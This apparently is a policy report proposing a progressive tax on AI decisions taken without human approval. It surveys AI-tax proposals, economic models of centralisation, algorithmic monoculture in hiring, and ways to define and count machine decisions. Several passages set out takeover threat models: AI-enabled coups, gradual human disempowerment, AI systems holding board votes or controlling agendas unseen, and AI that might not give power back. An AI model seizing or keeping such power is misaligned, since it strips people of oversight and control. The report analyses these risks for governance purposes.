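# Taxing autonomous AI decisions progressively to limit the concentration of decision-making power

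## The proposal and the tax terms it relies on

A decision tax is a proposed tax on the choices that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make without a person's approval. The rate would rise with how many people a choice reaches and how much it changes their lives. The tax is meant to keep the power to decide over other people from gathering in a few systems or firms, and to pay for AI infrastructure that everyone can use, such as public computing power, open models and the bodies that oversee AI. No country appears to levy such a tax, and nobody seems to have published a full design for one. Its parts exist separately in work on robot taxes, corrective taxes and how people might lose influence to machines.

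In this report, an autonomous decision is a choice that an AI system makes and that takes effect without a person approving that particular choice. Suppose a private contractor runs an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions) that rules on welfare claims for a country's welfare ministry. The agent handles five million claims a year. It reads each application, checks the claimant's income against tax records, and grants, cuts or refuses the benefit. Officials wrote the rules and will hear appeals, but none of them reviews a ruling before it takes effect. Thousands of caseworkers, some strict and some lenient, used to make these choices, but now one change to the model shifts every ruling in the country on the same day.

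Under a decision tax the contractor would pay for those rulings, and would pay far more for each than a firm whose agent sets the opening hours of a swimming pool. The argument for charging it has six premises:

1. AI concentrates decision-making power, meaning the ability to settle outcomes that bind or affect other people.
2. Tax officials can identify autonomous decisions. They can tell a ruling from the small steps that lead up to it, and they can tell whether a human really approved it.
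3. They can score impact. A refused disability pension has to count for more than a corrected address, on a scale that operators (the people or firms that put AI systems to work and benefit from them) cannot easily game.
4. A rising rate would discourage concentration. The contractor would hand some rulings back to people, or the ministry would divide the work among several independent systems.
5. The state can make someone pay, even when the model, the contractor and the claimants are in different countries.
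6. The government would spend the revenue well, on shared AI infrastructure.

The proposal depends on some of these premises more than others. If officials can't identify decisions, they have nothing to tax, and if they can't score impact, the rate can rise only with the number of decisions. A government that wasted the revenue might still discourage concentration by collecting the tax. The fourth and sixth premises also conflict, because the more the tax discourages large autonomous systems, the less money it raises for the public computing centre that depends on it.

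### What the tax terms mean

Governments tax to raise revenue, to redistribute it, and to regulate behaviour by making some activities more expensive and others cheaper. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Mellon University survey of the options, Faivre and Cen (2026) stress that one tax can do all three, but that its main purpose should shape the rest of its design. The decision tax is meant mainly to regulate behaviour and secondarily to raise revenue. In that respect it resembles the tax on autonomous AI that Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) propose, in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, as a means of control.

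The tax base is what a government taxes, such as income, petrol or, in this proposal, decisions. Faivre and Cen want a base that officials can measure and verify. This is easy for litres of petrol, and the second premise assumes that it is possible for decisions.

The marginal rate is the tax due on the next unit of the tax base. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator's first 100,000 decisions in a year are free, the next 900,000 cost one cent each, and any beyond a million cost ten cents each. The welfare contractor, with five million rulings a year, would owe $9,000 on the middle band and $400,000 on the top one, an average of about eight cents a ruling. But its choices depend on the marginal rate, because one more ruling costs ten cents and handing one back to a caseworker saves ten. Fifty unrelated contractors with 100,000 rulings each would owe nothing. This difference discourages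 concentration, but it also gives the contractor a reason to split its rulings among fifty shell companies. A real schedule would have to weigh the impact of the rulings as well as their number.

Tax incidence describes who ends up bearing a tax, regardless of who is legally required to pay it. The contractor pays the treasury and then raises its price to the ministry. The ministry covers the increase from general taxation or by reducing benefits, and if it reduces benefits, claimants bear a tax that was supposed to protect them. Faivre and Cen point out that passing the cost on is not always a failure, since a higher price is often how a corrective tax reduces demand for a harmful activity. That works when the buyer has an alternative. The ministry could go back to using caseworkers, but claimants can't switch to another welfare system.

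A Pigouvian tax charges for the harm an activity does to others. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the reasoning in 1920. A factory owner who doesn't pay for the damage from the factory's smoke will produce too much of it, so the tax makes the owner pay. The rate should equal the harm from one more unit of smoke, but officials often cannot estimate that figure, as Faivre and Cen note. The harm from one more ruling by an already dominant agent is even harder to estimate, because it is mostly a risk that the agent has a flaw or that someone will use it for their own ends, and nobody has a price for that risk.

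There is still a good argument for taxing the harm itself. Tech Policy Press' *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification* proposes a tax on the harmful spread of content by social-media algorithms. It objects to taxing advertising revenue instead, because a platform could lose revenue and pay less tax while spreading the same harmful material. Similar reasoning supports taxing decisions instead of profits. But the number of decisions is also an imperfect measure of power, since a thousand trivial decisions may give an operator less power than a single important one. The proposal therefore needs an impact score rather than a simple count.

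Rights-based harms, such as discrimination, may not suit a tax at all, according to Faivre and Cen. If the welfare agent refuses claims from one ethnic group more often than it should, the ten cents the contractor paid for each refusal does not make the refusals acceptable. A decision tax would have to work alongside laws that forbid such harms outright.

Earmarking means reserving the revenue of a tax for a stated purpose. US fuel taxes, for instance, go to the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads. An earmark in the statute prevents a government from spending the money on something unrelated, but also from moving it when needs change. The sixth premise implicitly depends on an earmark.

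### How it differs from other AI taxes

Several better-known proposals would also reach the welfare contractor, each of them for something other than the rulings.

A robot tax charges firms for machines that take over human work. The contractor would pay because caseworkers lost their jobs, and would pay the same whether the agent granted or refused every claim.

A token tax charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which providers already use to meter usage. The tax would be lower on a one-line refusal than on a refusal with a page of reasons, though a claimant would probably want the reasons.

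The news site PYMNTS describes a compute tax as "a levy on the processing power used to train and run AI systems". The operator of a small, efficient model that makes decisions about millions of livelihoods would owe little, while a studio that uses AI to generate film effects might owe a great deal.

A tax on AI profits applies to what a company has left after costs. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a progressive tax, as the decision tax would be, but its rate rises with profit. A profit tax can miss a company that decides many outcomes for other people while losing money. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading AI companies, make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States.

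### From the robot tax to 2026

The idea of taxing what machines contribute reached a legislature in May 2016, with the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) on robotics. Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament's legal affairs committee, wrote it. According to Social Europe's *Taxing The Robots?* (2017), the draft suggested that companies might have to report "the extent and proportion of the contribution of robotics and AI" to their results, for tax and social security purposes. The committee's January 2017 version kept this reporting duty, which was not yet a tax.

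On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament called for EU-wide rules on robots, including liability rules, but rejected a proposal to tax robot owners. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the tax would have paid to support or retrain workers who lost their jobs to robots. The International Federation of Robotics had argued that the tax would hurt innovation and competitiveness. New Atlas quoted Delvaux as complaining that the opponents had rejected "an open-minded and forward-looking debate".

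Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates then endorsed a robot tax, and according to MIT Technology Review (2020), the vote and his endorsement set off the wider debate. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from a think tank that opposes such taxes, traces today's compute-tax proposals to the same moment. The argument in 2017 was that robots would displace workers, tax revenue from wages would fall, and governments would need to replace it.

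Economists criticized the plan. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University argued that it would discourage firms from investing in robots and so lower growth, and that where robots work alongside people, it would also reduce hiring and slow wage growth.

Gates returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay, adding AI tokens to what he would tax. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens* (Pringle, 2026) summarises his argument. An American employer who hires a person pays payroll tax on the wages, while one who buys a robot can usually write off the cost at once, so the tax system favours the machine. A tax would slow the replacement of workers "a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. Gates wants to exempt purely beneficial uses, such as those that make medicine cheaper. He replies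 to his 2017 critics that they leave out the value of work to people and society, and that a world with so much innovation can tolerate some inefficiency.

The robot-tax debate is about jobs and public budgets. In a lecture reported in Marquette Today's *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reuven Avi-Yonah, the tax lawyer behind the proposal on autonomous AI, said the robot tax was "primarily about raising revenue". The debate offers very little to a country that has full employment and a balanced budget but lets a single AI agent decide every welfare claim. Seamans's objection does apply to a decision tax, however. If the agent decides claims in a day when caseworkers took two months, most claimants are better off, and a decision tax would also tax that improvement.

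### The nearest published relatives

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI step by step, comes closest to the proposal in aim. Its list of ways to prevent excessive AI influence includes a progressive tax on the revenues that AI generates, rather than on AI decisions, to redistribute resources to people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. The paper says such measures would often sacrifice some of AI's potential value, would depend on international coordination, and would probably serve "mostly as stopgaps".

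*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design to this proposal. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would get an "activity passport", a record of its legal owner, place of operation, type of task and output. A ledger would then divide the value of each job among people, software, robots, data and other capital, based partly on estimates of how much value would be lost without each. The machine would have no legal standing and owe no tax. Its owner would pay a rate multiplied by the value that AI and robots added, less allowed costs. The rate would start from a baseline, rise with five measures, including the replacement of workers and market concentration, and fall with four others, including staff training and new kinds of human jobs.

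The scheme has most of what a decision tax needs, including a register, a named taxpayer and a rate that responds to social effects. But it would tax the welfare contractor on the value that the agent adds, which is roughly what the ministry pays for processing claims. The tax base does not include the effect of the rulings on five million claimants. The scheme is also still a design, with a worked example from city logistics and a plan for testing it in simulation.

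A third related proposal, Brookings' *Navigating the future of work*, links a robot tax to legal personality for robots, under which a machine would hold rights and duties in its own name, as a company does. It suggests separating simple automated machines from systems that learn and make autonomous decisions. It uses autonomy to help decide which machines get legal personality, rather than to measure how much tax they owe.

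Surveys of the field in 2026 leave the same gap. In *Future tax policy* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood review the common proposals for taxing AI, which range from taxes on robots and computing power to taxes on tokens and digital services. They add that it may one day make sense to tax the resources accumulated by artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. Like a decision tax, this would respond to AI systems that gather too much, but it would tax their resources instead of their decisions. A second Brookings survey, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, followed in October. Bills in Congress, meanwhile, target AI companies' stock or uses of AI that lead to job cuts.

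Ramzanali's list, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in October 2026, is the most useful check because it is meant to show how many options there are. It has ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general reforms. These include a token tax, a robotaxi tax and an entry for AI personhood. None of the 34 uses decisions themselves as the tax base. Ramzanali does share the proposal's concern with power, though, and writes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power.

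Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they wanted to achieve. The decision tax, by contrast, has a fairly clear aim but an unclear base. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, on the older proposals: "What counts as one robot?" Decisions are harder to count than robots, which are at least physical objects. The welfare agent may make forty small choices in reaching a single refusal, and the tax office would have to determine whether that is one decision or forty.

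## How AI could concentrate decision-making power

The case for a decision tax assumes that AI concentrates decision-making power, but people who accept this can worry about quite different things. A few people or firms could come to control the systems that make decisions. The systems could come to make decisions with no person in control. Or decisions within an organisation could move from staff such as caseworkers and shop managers to headquarters.

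A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would remove this need, because leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them. After such a coup, one person would make all the decisions and AI systems would carry them out.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes a much milder case. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when its shops should mix dough, which cookies they should promote and when they should hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said co-founder Debbi Fields. Shop managers lost most of their discretion, but the company gained no power over the public, who could buy cookies elsewhere.

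Suppose a hundred towns each build their own AI agent to rule on welfare claims and gradually stop checking its decisions. Nobody in any of the towns then decides who gets help, even though no company dominates and no power has moved to the capital.

Wealth is separate from decision-making power. A pension fund may own a tenth of an AI company and collect dividends without any say in what the company's systems decide. The welfare contractor may lose money every year and still settle five million claims. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly describes how people could grow richer in absolute terms while losing influence over the economy. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies might therefore equalise incomes without returning any decisions to them.

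### Why central control could become more efficient

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could ever have the information, because much of it is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is about to drive home half empty, or hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide.

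Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, in a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), ask what happens to this argument when machines can collect and use such knowledge. They rely on the property-rights theory of the firm, in which the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations that no contract covers.

In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. No contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns the café and its ovens, she can still earn money from what she learns after a quarrel with the chain. If headquarters owns them, she needs its consent to earn anything from that knowledge, so she has less reason to acquire it.

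Central ownership also has an advantage, because headquarters can make the cafés work together. The model compares the effects using two numbers. Lambda (λ) is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Alpha (α), between zero and one, is how productive her effort is without headquarters, as a fraction of its productivity with headquarters.

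The model divides the profits by the Shapley value, a rule that imagines the three parties joining the business one at a time and pays each the average of what it adds over all six possible orders. In half of the orders the manager joins before headquarters does. She can then produce something only if she owns her café, which adds α/2 to her incentive. In one order she joins headquarters while the other manager is still absent. That adds 1/6 if the managers own their cafés and λ/6 if headquarters owns both. The other two orders add the same amount under either arrangement. So central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

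λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If α is 0.2, the condition is met when coordination raises productivity by more than 60%.

This assumes that headquarters can obtain what the manager knows. If it can't, its ovens are useless without her, the gain from coordination disappears, and local ownership is better, as Hayek thought. AI makes that knowledge easier to obtain. It can read old records that nobody had time to search, learn a skilled worker's habits from recordings of the work, and find patterns that no worker had noticed. Once headquarters can copy the manager's knowledge, the condition above applies again.

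Hayek's other obstacle was that a central decision-maker can attend to only so much. Suppose the chain has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Central ownership is then sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow ten of them, coordination would have to make effort about twelve times as productive to meet the condition. If AI lets headquarters follow all hundred, 1.2 times is enough. The exact figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the model assumes that coordination benefits every café by the same factor, and centralisation can be worthwhile even when the condition fails. But they show how a change in processing capacity alone could change whether centralisation is worthwhile.

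Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Trends over the past few decades are consistent with this prediction. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across the US private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger.

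Most of this happened before modern AI, though, and cheap imports or mergers could explain some of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave testing whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions to later research.

They also give reasons to expect exceptions. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has seen few examples of them, so a ministry might want a caseworker to handle those claims. Laws may require a human decision. AI can also carry knowledge from the centre to the branches, as well as the other way, so a small café could use expertise that only a headquarters used to have. They expect the benefits of coordination to outweigh these considerations where the branches depend heavily on one another.

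The local knowledge that AI copies may not last. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, explains that AI agents give people less reason to learn, and that the shared knowledge shrinks because it is built up by individual learning. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate agents do more harm than good. A chain that copied its managers' knowledge and then dismissed them might find ten years later that tastes had changed and nobody had learned the new ones.

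### Three ways to lose a say

The café model is about who should own the ovens if the aim is profit, but it doesn't measure how much say people have lost. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Both work at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

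A decisive coalition is a group that can settle an outcome if its members agree. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

On a board of seven people that licenses care homes by majority vote, any four can settle a case, so the minimal coalitions have four members. There are 35 of these coalitions, and each person belongs to 20.

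AI could reduce the members' power in three ways. The first is that people drop out of the decision, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. Suppose software now prepares the files, and the ministry cuts the board from seven members to three to save money. Two members can then settle a case, and there are only three minimal coalitions. Humans still cast every vote, but four people no longer have one. If the ministry then lets the software grant routine licences without a vote, no group of board members decides those cases.

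AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power of their own. Suppose the board keeps its seven seats but three go to AI systems. There are still 35 possible four-member majorities, but only one is entirely human, so the people can outvote the AI systems only if all four agree. If the three systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, they need only one human vote to win. If the ministry gives them a fourth seat, they can win without any human votes.

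Agenda control requires no seats at all. Seven people vote, and the software only decides which options they vote on and in what order. Suppose a care home applies and the members rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Full licence | Limited licence | Refusal |
| Two | Limited licence | Refusal | Full licence |
| Two | Refusal | Full licence | Limited licence |

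The board prefers a full licence to a limited one by five votes to two, and a limited licence to refusal by the same margin, but it prefers refusal to a full licence by four to three. If the board votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins. The software can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. An auditor who counted votes would still find 35 minimal coalitions, all made up of humans.

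Members who recognised this could vote tactically, but that might not help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who has no vote, faces an odd number of voters and can choose each new proposal after seeing the last result. Even when the voters think ahead, the setter can get its favourite policy given enough rounds, provided that for every other policy there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer.

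The result also depends on the agenda setter having its own goal and being the only one who can make proposals. Software that lists options by a rule the board chose has much less power, and the board could limit that power further by letting any member add an option. Human officials have always shaped agendas too, but Boudreaux worries in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people would never learn which options the AI had left out.

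Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. On the licensing board, this would mean that the same group, or the software alone, settled every application and nobody else's agreement mattered. A human dictator would also satisfy that definition, so an auditor can't tell from the number of coalitions whether machines or a few people have taken control, and has to look at who is in them.

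Boudreaux gives several reasons why AI control, once reached, might be permanent. The systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of procedures would be expensive. This seems right for a care-home board that has dismissed its inspectors, but less so for one that still trains them.

The mathematics shows that such an end state is possible, but not that any real institution is close to it. In June 2026 RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model to actual decisions. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of tasks the AI handles. Some of these signs are ambiguous. The board might override the software less each year because its members have stopped scrutinizing the recommendations or because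 the software has improved.

### Why people might keep handing over decisions

In each version of the licensing board, someone chose to bring in the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers an explanation of why people would keep making such choices even if they disliked the result.

The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Voters and consumers have some explicit control over governments and companies. Less obviously, they are also protected because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats these people badly will find it hard to govern. If AI can do their work better and more cheaply, the government no longer needs their cooperation, and they lose this protection even if everyone keeps the right to vote.

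Competition pushes firms and countries to hand decisions to AI. A firm that keeps human managers loses business to one that replaces them, and a country that insists on human officials may fall behind its neighbours. When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others. Companies that run on AI can spend their profits lobbying for looser rules, which let AI spread further, and AI-made news and entertainment may make the change seem normal. None of this requires a coup or a rogue machine. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose their influence over the systems they live under.

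Although it proposes taxing AI revenues, *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI has little reason to care what its citizens think. It compares such a state to rentier states, which are funded by oil or other natural resources and so don't have to bargain with their people for revenue. A decision tax carries the same risk, because a treasury that depended on the welfare contractor's payments would have a reason to keep the agent ruling on claims. Officials who proposed bringing back caseworkers would have to explain the lost revenue.

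*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The objection has force for the early stages, when people who are losing their jobs and influence still have votes they could use to slow the process. It has less force later if votes come to matter less, as they do in the scenario.

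Another objection is that someone has to own the machines. If AI companies earn enormous profits, their human shareholders will choose how to spend the money. A few people would then be in control, which calls for different remedies than if nobody were. People can also lose relative power without being harmed. European aristocrats lost a good deal of it during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret this. But they lost it mostly to other people, and many stayed rich because the law still protected their property. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can't count on such protection once nobody needs them.

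The evidence for the whole scenario is still mostly reasoning and historical comparison. The history of oil states supports the link between revenue and accountability, but no government yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI.

### One model behind many firms

Decisions can also become centralised without any firm growing or any official giving up a vote. If fifty independent lenders all use the same model to assess borrowers, a borrower rejected by one will probably be rejected by the rest. Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture.

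Firms can concentrate decision-making power without meaning to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which two firms hire from the same pool. Each can use its own screening method or a more accurate one that is available to both. In some cases, each firm does better with the shared method whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, together they hire weaker people than if both had kept their own methods, because two independent judgments contain more information than one slightly better judgment used twice.

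*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It uses data on about four million job applications sent to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 and screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Employers typically rejected applicants who were not recommended, often before any human had looked at the application. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would predict.

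For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm was about what chance would predict. The comparison is suggestive, but the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, so even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones.

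The system did not shut anyone out completely. Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers, and when Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people apply for only a handful of jobs. In the simulation, an applicant needed about 25 applications to be almost certain of a recommendation, compared with ten if the models had judged independently.

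Hedden and Raghavan doubt that any of this does much harm. If there are ninety jobs and a hundred applicants, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. A single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because there is only one system to inspect. They accept that a variety of algorithms can use more information, though a single system that combined them might do as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms can avoid much of the damage if they consider that their rivals see the same ranking, instead of all interviewing the same top candidates.

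These are good answers to the charge that monoculture leaves more people unemployed. They are weaker for benefits, licences and loans, which often have no fixed number to hand out. Anyone above the threshold can get a loan, so a borrower with five independent assessments has more chances than one with a single assessment. Hedden and Raghavan agree that a fixed threshold would have this effect, but they set that possibility aside for hiring because it would imply that there were more jobs.

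The answers also concern welfare and fairness rather than power. Pymetrics could have altered people's job prospects at all 156 employers at once by changing how it scored its games, though it owned none of the employers and none had voted for the change. That would be a kind of decision-making power even if the new scores were better.

How long such uniformity lasts seems to depend on the market. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose the carriers. The models' choices are extremely uniform on the first day, but whether they stay that way depends on how prices, capacity and ratings respond. When a popular carrier fills up or raises its prices, the models have to choose others. A welfare system has no such mechanism, because repeating a wrongful refusal doesn't make the next one harder.

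A decision tax could easily miss this form of concentration. The fifty small contractors in the earlier example would owe nothing even if the same model made all their rulings. The tax office would detect this only if it recorded which model made each decision as well as which firm used it.

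## Which machine decisions could be taxed and how they would be recorded

Someone has to define which decisions are taxable before a tax office can record which model made them. Tax scholars have proposed two definitions of autonomous AI that might help, but both classify whole systems rather than the individual decisions that a decision tax has to classify.

### Two definitions of autonomous AI

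The tax scholar Lucas de Lima Carvalho proposed the narrower definition in 2019. In Wolters Kluwer's question-and-answer series *The International Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AAI)*, Carvalho explains that an autonomous system must meet three conditions: it can do the tasks that people associate with human intelligence "and beyond", no human controls it directly or indirectly, and it has "full managerial power over its own actions and resources".

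One of Carvalho's examples is an AI that runs an automated factory making robotic bees. The machine would manage its own assets, and no human would have a valid claim to them. Carvalho worries that its income would go to "no one", because the law does not treat the machine as a person. A later article in the Wolters Kluwer series repeats this concern.

No current system seems to qualify under Carvalho's definition, which considers people to be in control of an AI system if they profit from it, own its assets and intellectual property, and can stop it. Avi-Yonah and colleagues point out that this excludes ChatGPT, because OpenAI owns it. It also excludes the welfare agent, whose owners make money from it and can switch it off. A tax based on this definition would raise nothing today, and it would raise nothing from the welfare agent as long as somebody owned it, however many claims it settled.

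Avi-Yonah and colleagues want to tax systems like ChatGPT, so they drop the ownership test. They call an AI autonomous if it learns from experience in such a way that neither its programmers nor its corporate owner can "dictate, replicate, or predict" its behaviour. They give the examples of AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's programs for playing the board game Go and working out the structure of proteins.

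The argument depends heavily on the claim about learning, which Avi-Yonah and colleagues assert without testing. The claim was true of AlphaGo during training, when the program improved by playing against itself. But its developers froze its parameters, the numbers that determine how it plays, before it played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and it doesn't get better by analysing another protein.

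Language models usually work the same way. A released version keeps the same parameters through every conversation until its developer replaces it. It can seem to learn during a conversation because it rereads the earlier messages. Many agents also write notes to files and read them later, which is closer to learning from experience, though the operator can read, edit or delete the notes. Recommendation systems fit the description best, because companies often retrain them on what users click.

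If the welfare contractor keeps the model version, the claimant's file, its agent's notes and the random numbers the agent used, it can in principle rerun a ruling and get the same result. In practice, rounding differences between runs can change the output unless the contractor sets up its servers to avoid them. A contractor that could "replicate" decisions this way would have a good argument that its agent was not autonomous, even though nobody approved any of the rulings.

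The contractor still can't predict how the agent will rule on an unusual claim, because the model is complex. This would be true even if the model never learned anything after its release. But a tax on unpredictable systems would be too broad, since it would also cover a chatbot that writes poems.

A decision tax needs to ask whether a choice took effect without a person approving it. The answers differ from those of both definitions:

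| System | Autonomous for Carvalho? | Autonomous for Avi-Yonah and colleagues? | Takes effect without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory AI that manages its own assets | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| ChatGPT suggesting a recipe | No | Yes | No, the cook decides |
| AlphaFold | No | Yes | No, it only informs biologists |
| Welfare agent | No | Yes, unless the contractor can replay its rulings | Yes |
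| Fixed benefits formula | No | No | Yes |

Fixed formulas are hard to classify. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, estimated welfare debts by spreading recipients' annual income evenly over the year, and wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of them. Anyone could have predicted the bills with a calculator, and few people would call the formula AI. But if a decision tax exempted such formulas, the welfare contractor could avoid the tax by replacing its AI agent with a cruder formula.

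### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and a clerk confirms the refusal two seconds later. A person has formally approved the refusal, but a clerk working at that speed would get through 14,400 applications in an eight-hour day and can't have read any of them.

This problem already arises in European data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A tax office could likewise attribute the refusal to the model whenever clerks almost always follow it, but careful clerks would also almost always follow a very good model.

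A better test might be to plant errors. The tax office could add 50 files with plainly wrong recommendations to a batch of 10,000. If the clerks caught 45 of them, the office would accept their approvals, and if they caught only 3, it would tax the whole batch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans.

A recommendation feed poses a different difficulty because it makes so many decisions and nobody approves them individually. If 100 million people each open an app ten times a day, the feed makes 365 billion rankings a year, 73,000 times the number of rulings the welfare agent makes. Engineers did approve the ranking formula, just as the ministry approved the welfare model, but if approving a system counted as approving all its choices, there would be almost nothing left to tax.

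Most of these rankings have little effect, since a user can scroll past a post. But a newspaper that vanishes from everyone's feed can do nothing about it. The tax office could therefore ignore individual rankings and count events such as account suspensions and publisher demotions. This method would miss gradual changes to what people see, which may matter more.

There is little reason to tax the decisions an agent makes in booking one trip, even if it makes 400 tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a flight search). Perhaps 395 of the calls only look something up. In the other five, the agent reserves a seat, pays for it, books a hotel, cancels it and books a better one. Only those five change anything outside the agent, and they bind only the traveller who asked for them. If the traveller confirms the payments, even fewer are autonomous.

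Finally, suppose the welfare contractor replaces its single agent with a team of 300. Some check incomes, some argue for or against the claimant, and one makes the ruling. If every agent's conclusions were taxed, the contractor would owe far more for the team than for a single agent that reached the same result, giving it a reason to drop the agents that argue for claimants. If each agent instead had its own tax-free allowance of 100,000 decisions, the figure in the earlier example, the contractor could spread its five million rulings over fifty agents and owe nothing. Even with a reliable identifier for every agent, the office would have to count one ruling per claim and add up the rulings by operator.

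### What to count

These cases suggest four possible units. The table applies them to one refused welfare claim, using invented figures:

| Unit | Count for one refusal | How the contractor could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | Put many rulings into one order, or add a clerk who approves everything |
| Action | 40 | Combine many small steps into one large one |
| Task | 1 | Define a whole month's claims as a single task |
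| Token | 6,000 | Give shorter reasons, or use a model that thinks less |

Tasks are the easiest unit to manipulate, because the operator decides where one ends and the next begins. The number of actions depends on how engineers wrote the software. Tokens have a fairly clear technical definition, but they measure how much text the model handles rather than the decisions it makes. Decisions are the closest to what the tax is meant to target, but they are the hardest to define in general.

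Machine decisions are easier to define where the law already defines them. Refused welfare claims and many tax assessments, visa refusals and licence applications lead to a formal notice that can be appealed. The tax office could count one decision per person per notice, however the machine reached it, so a contractor would not reduce its tax by putting a thousand refusals into one order.

Notices also make cheating harder. Value-added tax works partly because the buyer and seller both have a record of the same sale. Here the claimant has the letter, and the ministry knows how many claims it sent to the contractor. The contractor would only have to add the model and version it used, the time of the ruling, and the name of anyone who approved it. It could record these in an activity passport like the one Syed and colleagues propose.

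This would work for welfare, licences and loans, but much less well for power exercised without paperwork. The care-home board's software could determine the result by setting the order of the votes, and a scheduling program could give some nurses all the night shifts, without either ever issuing a notice.

### Taxes on cancelled trading orders

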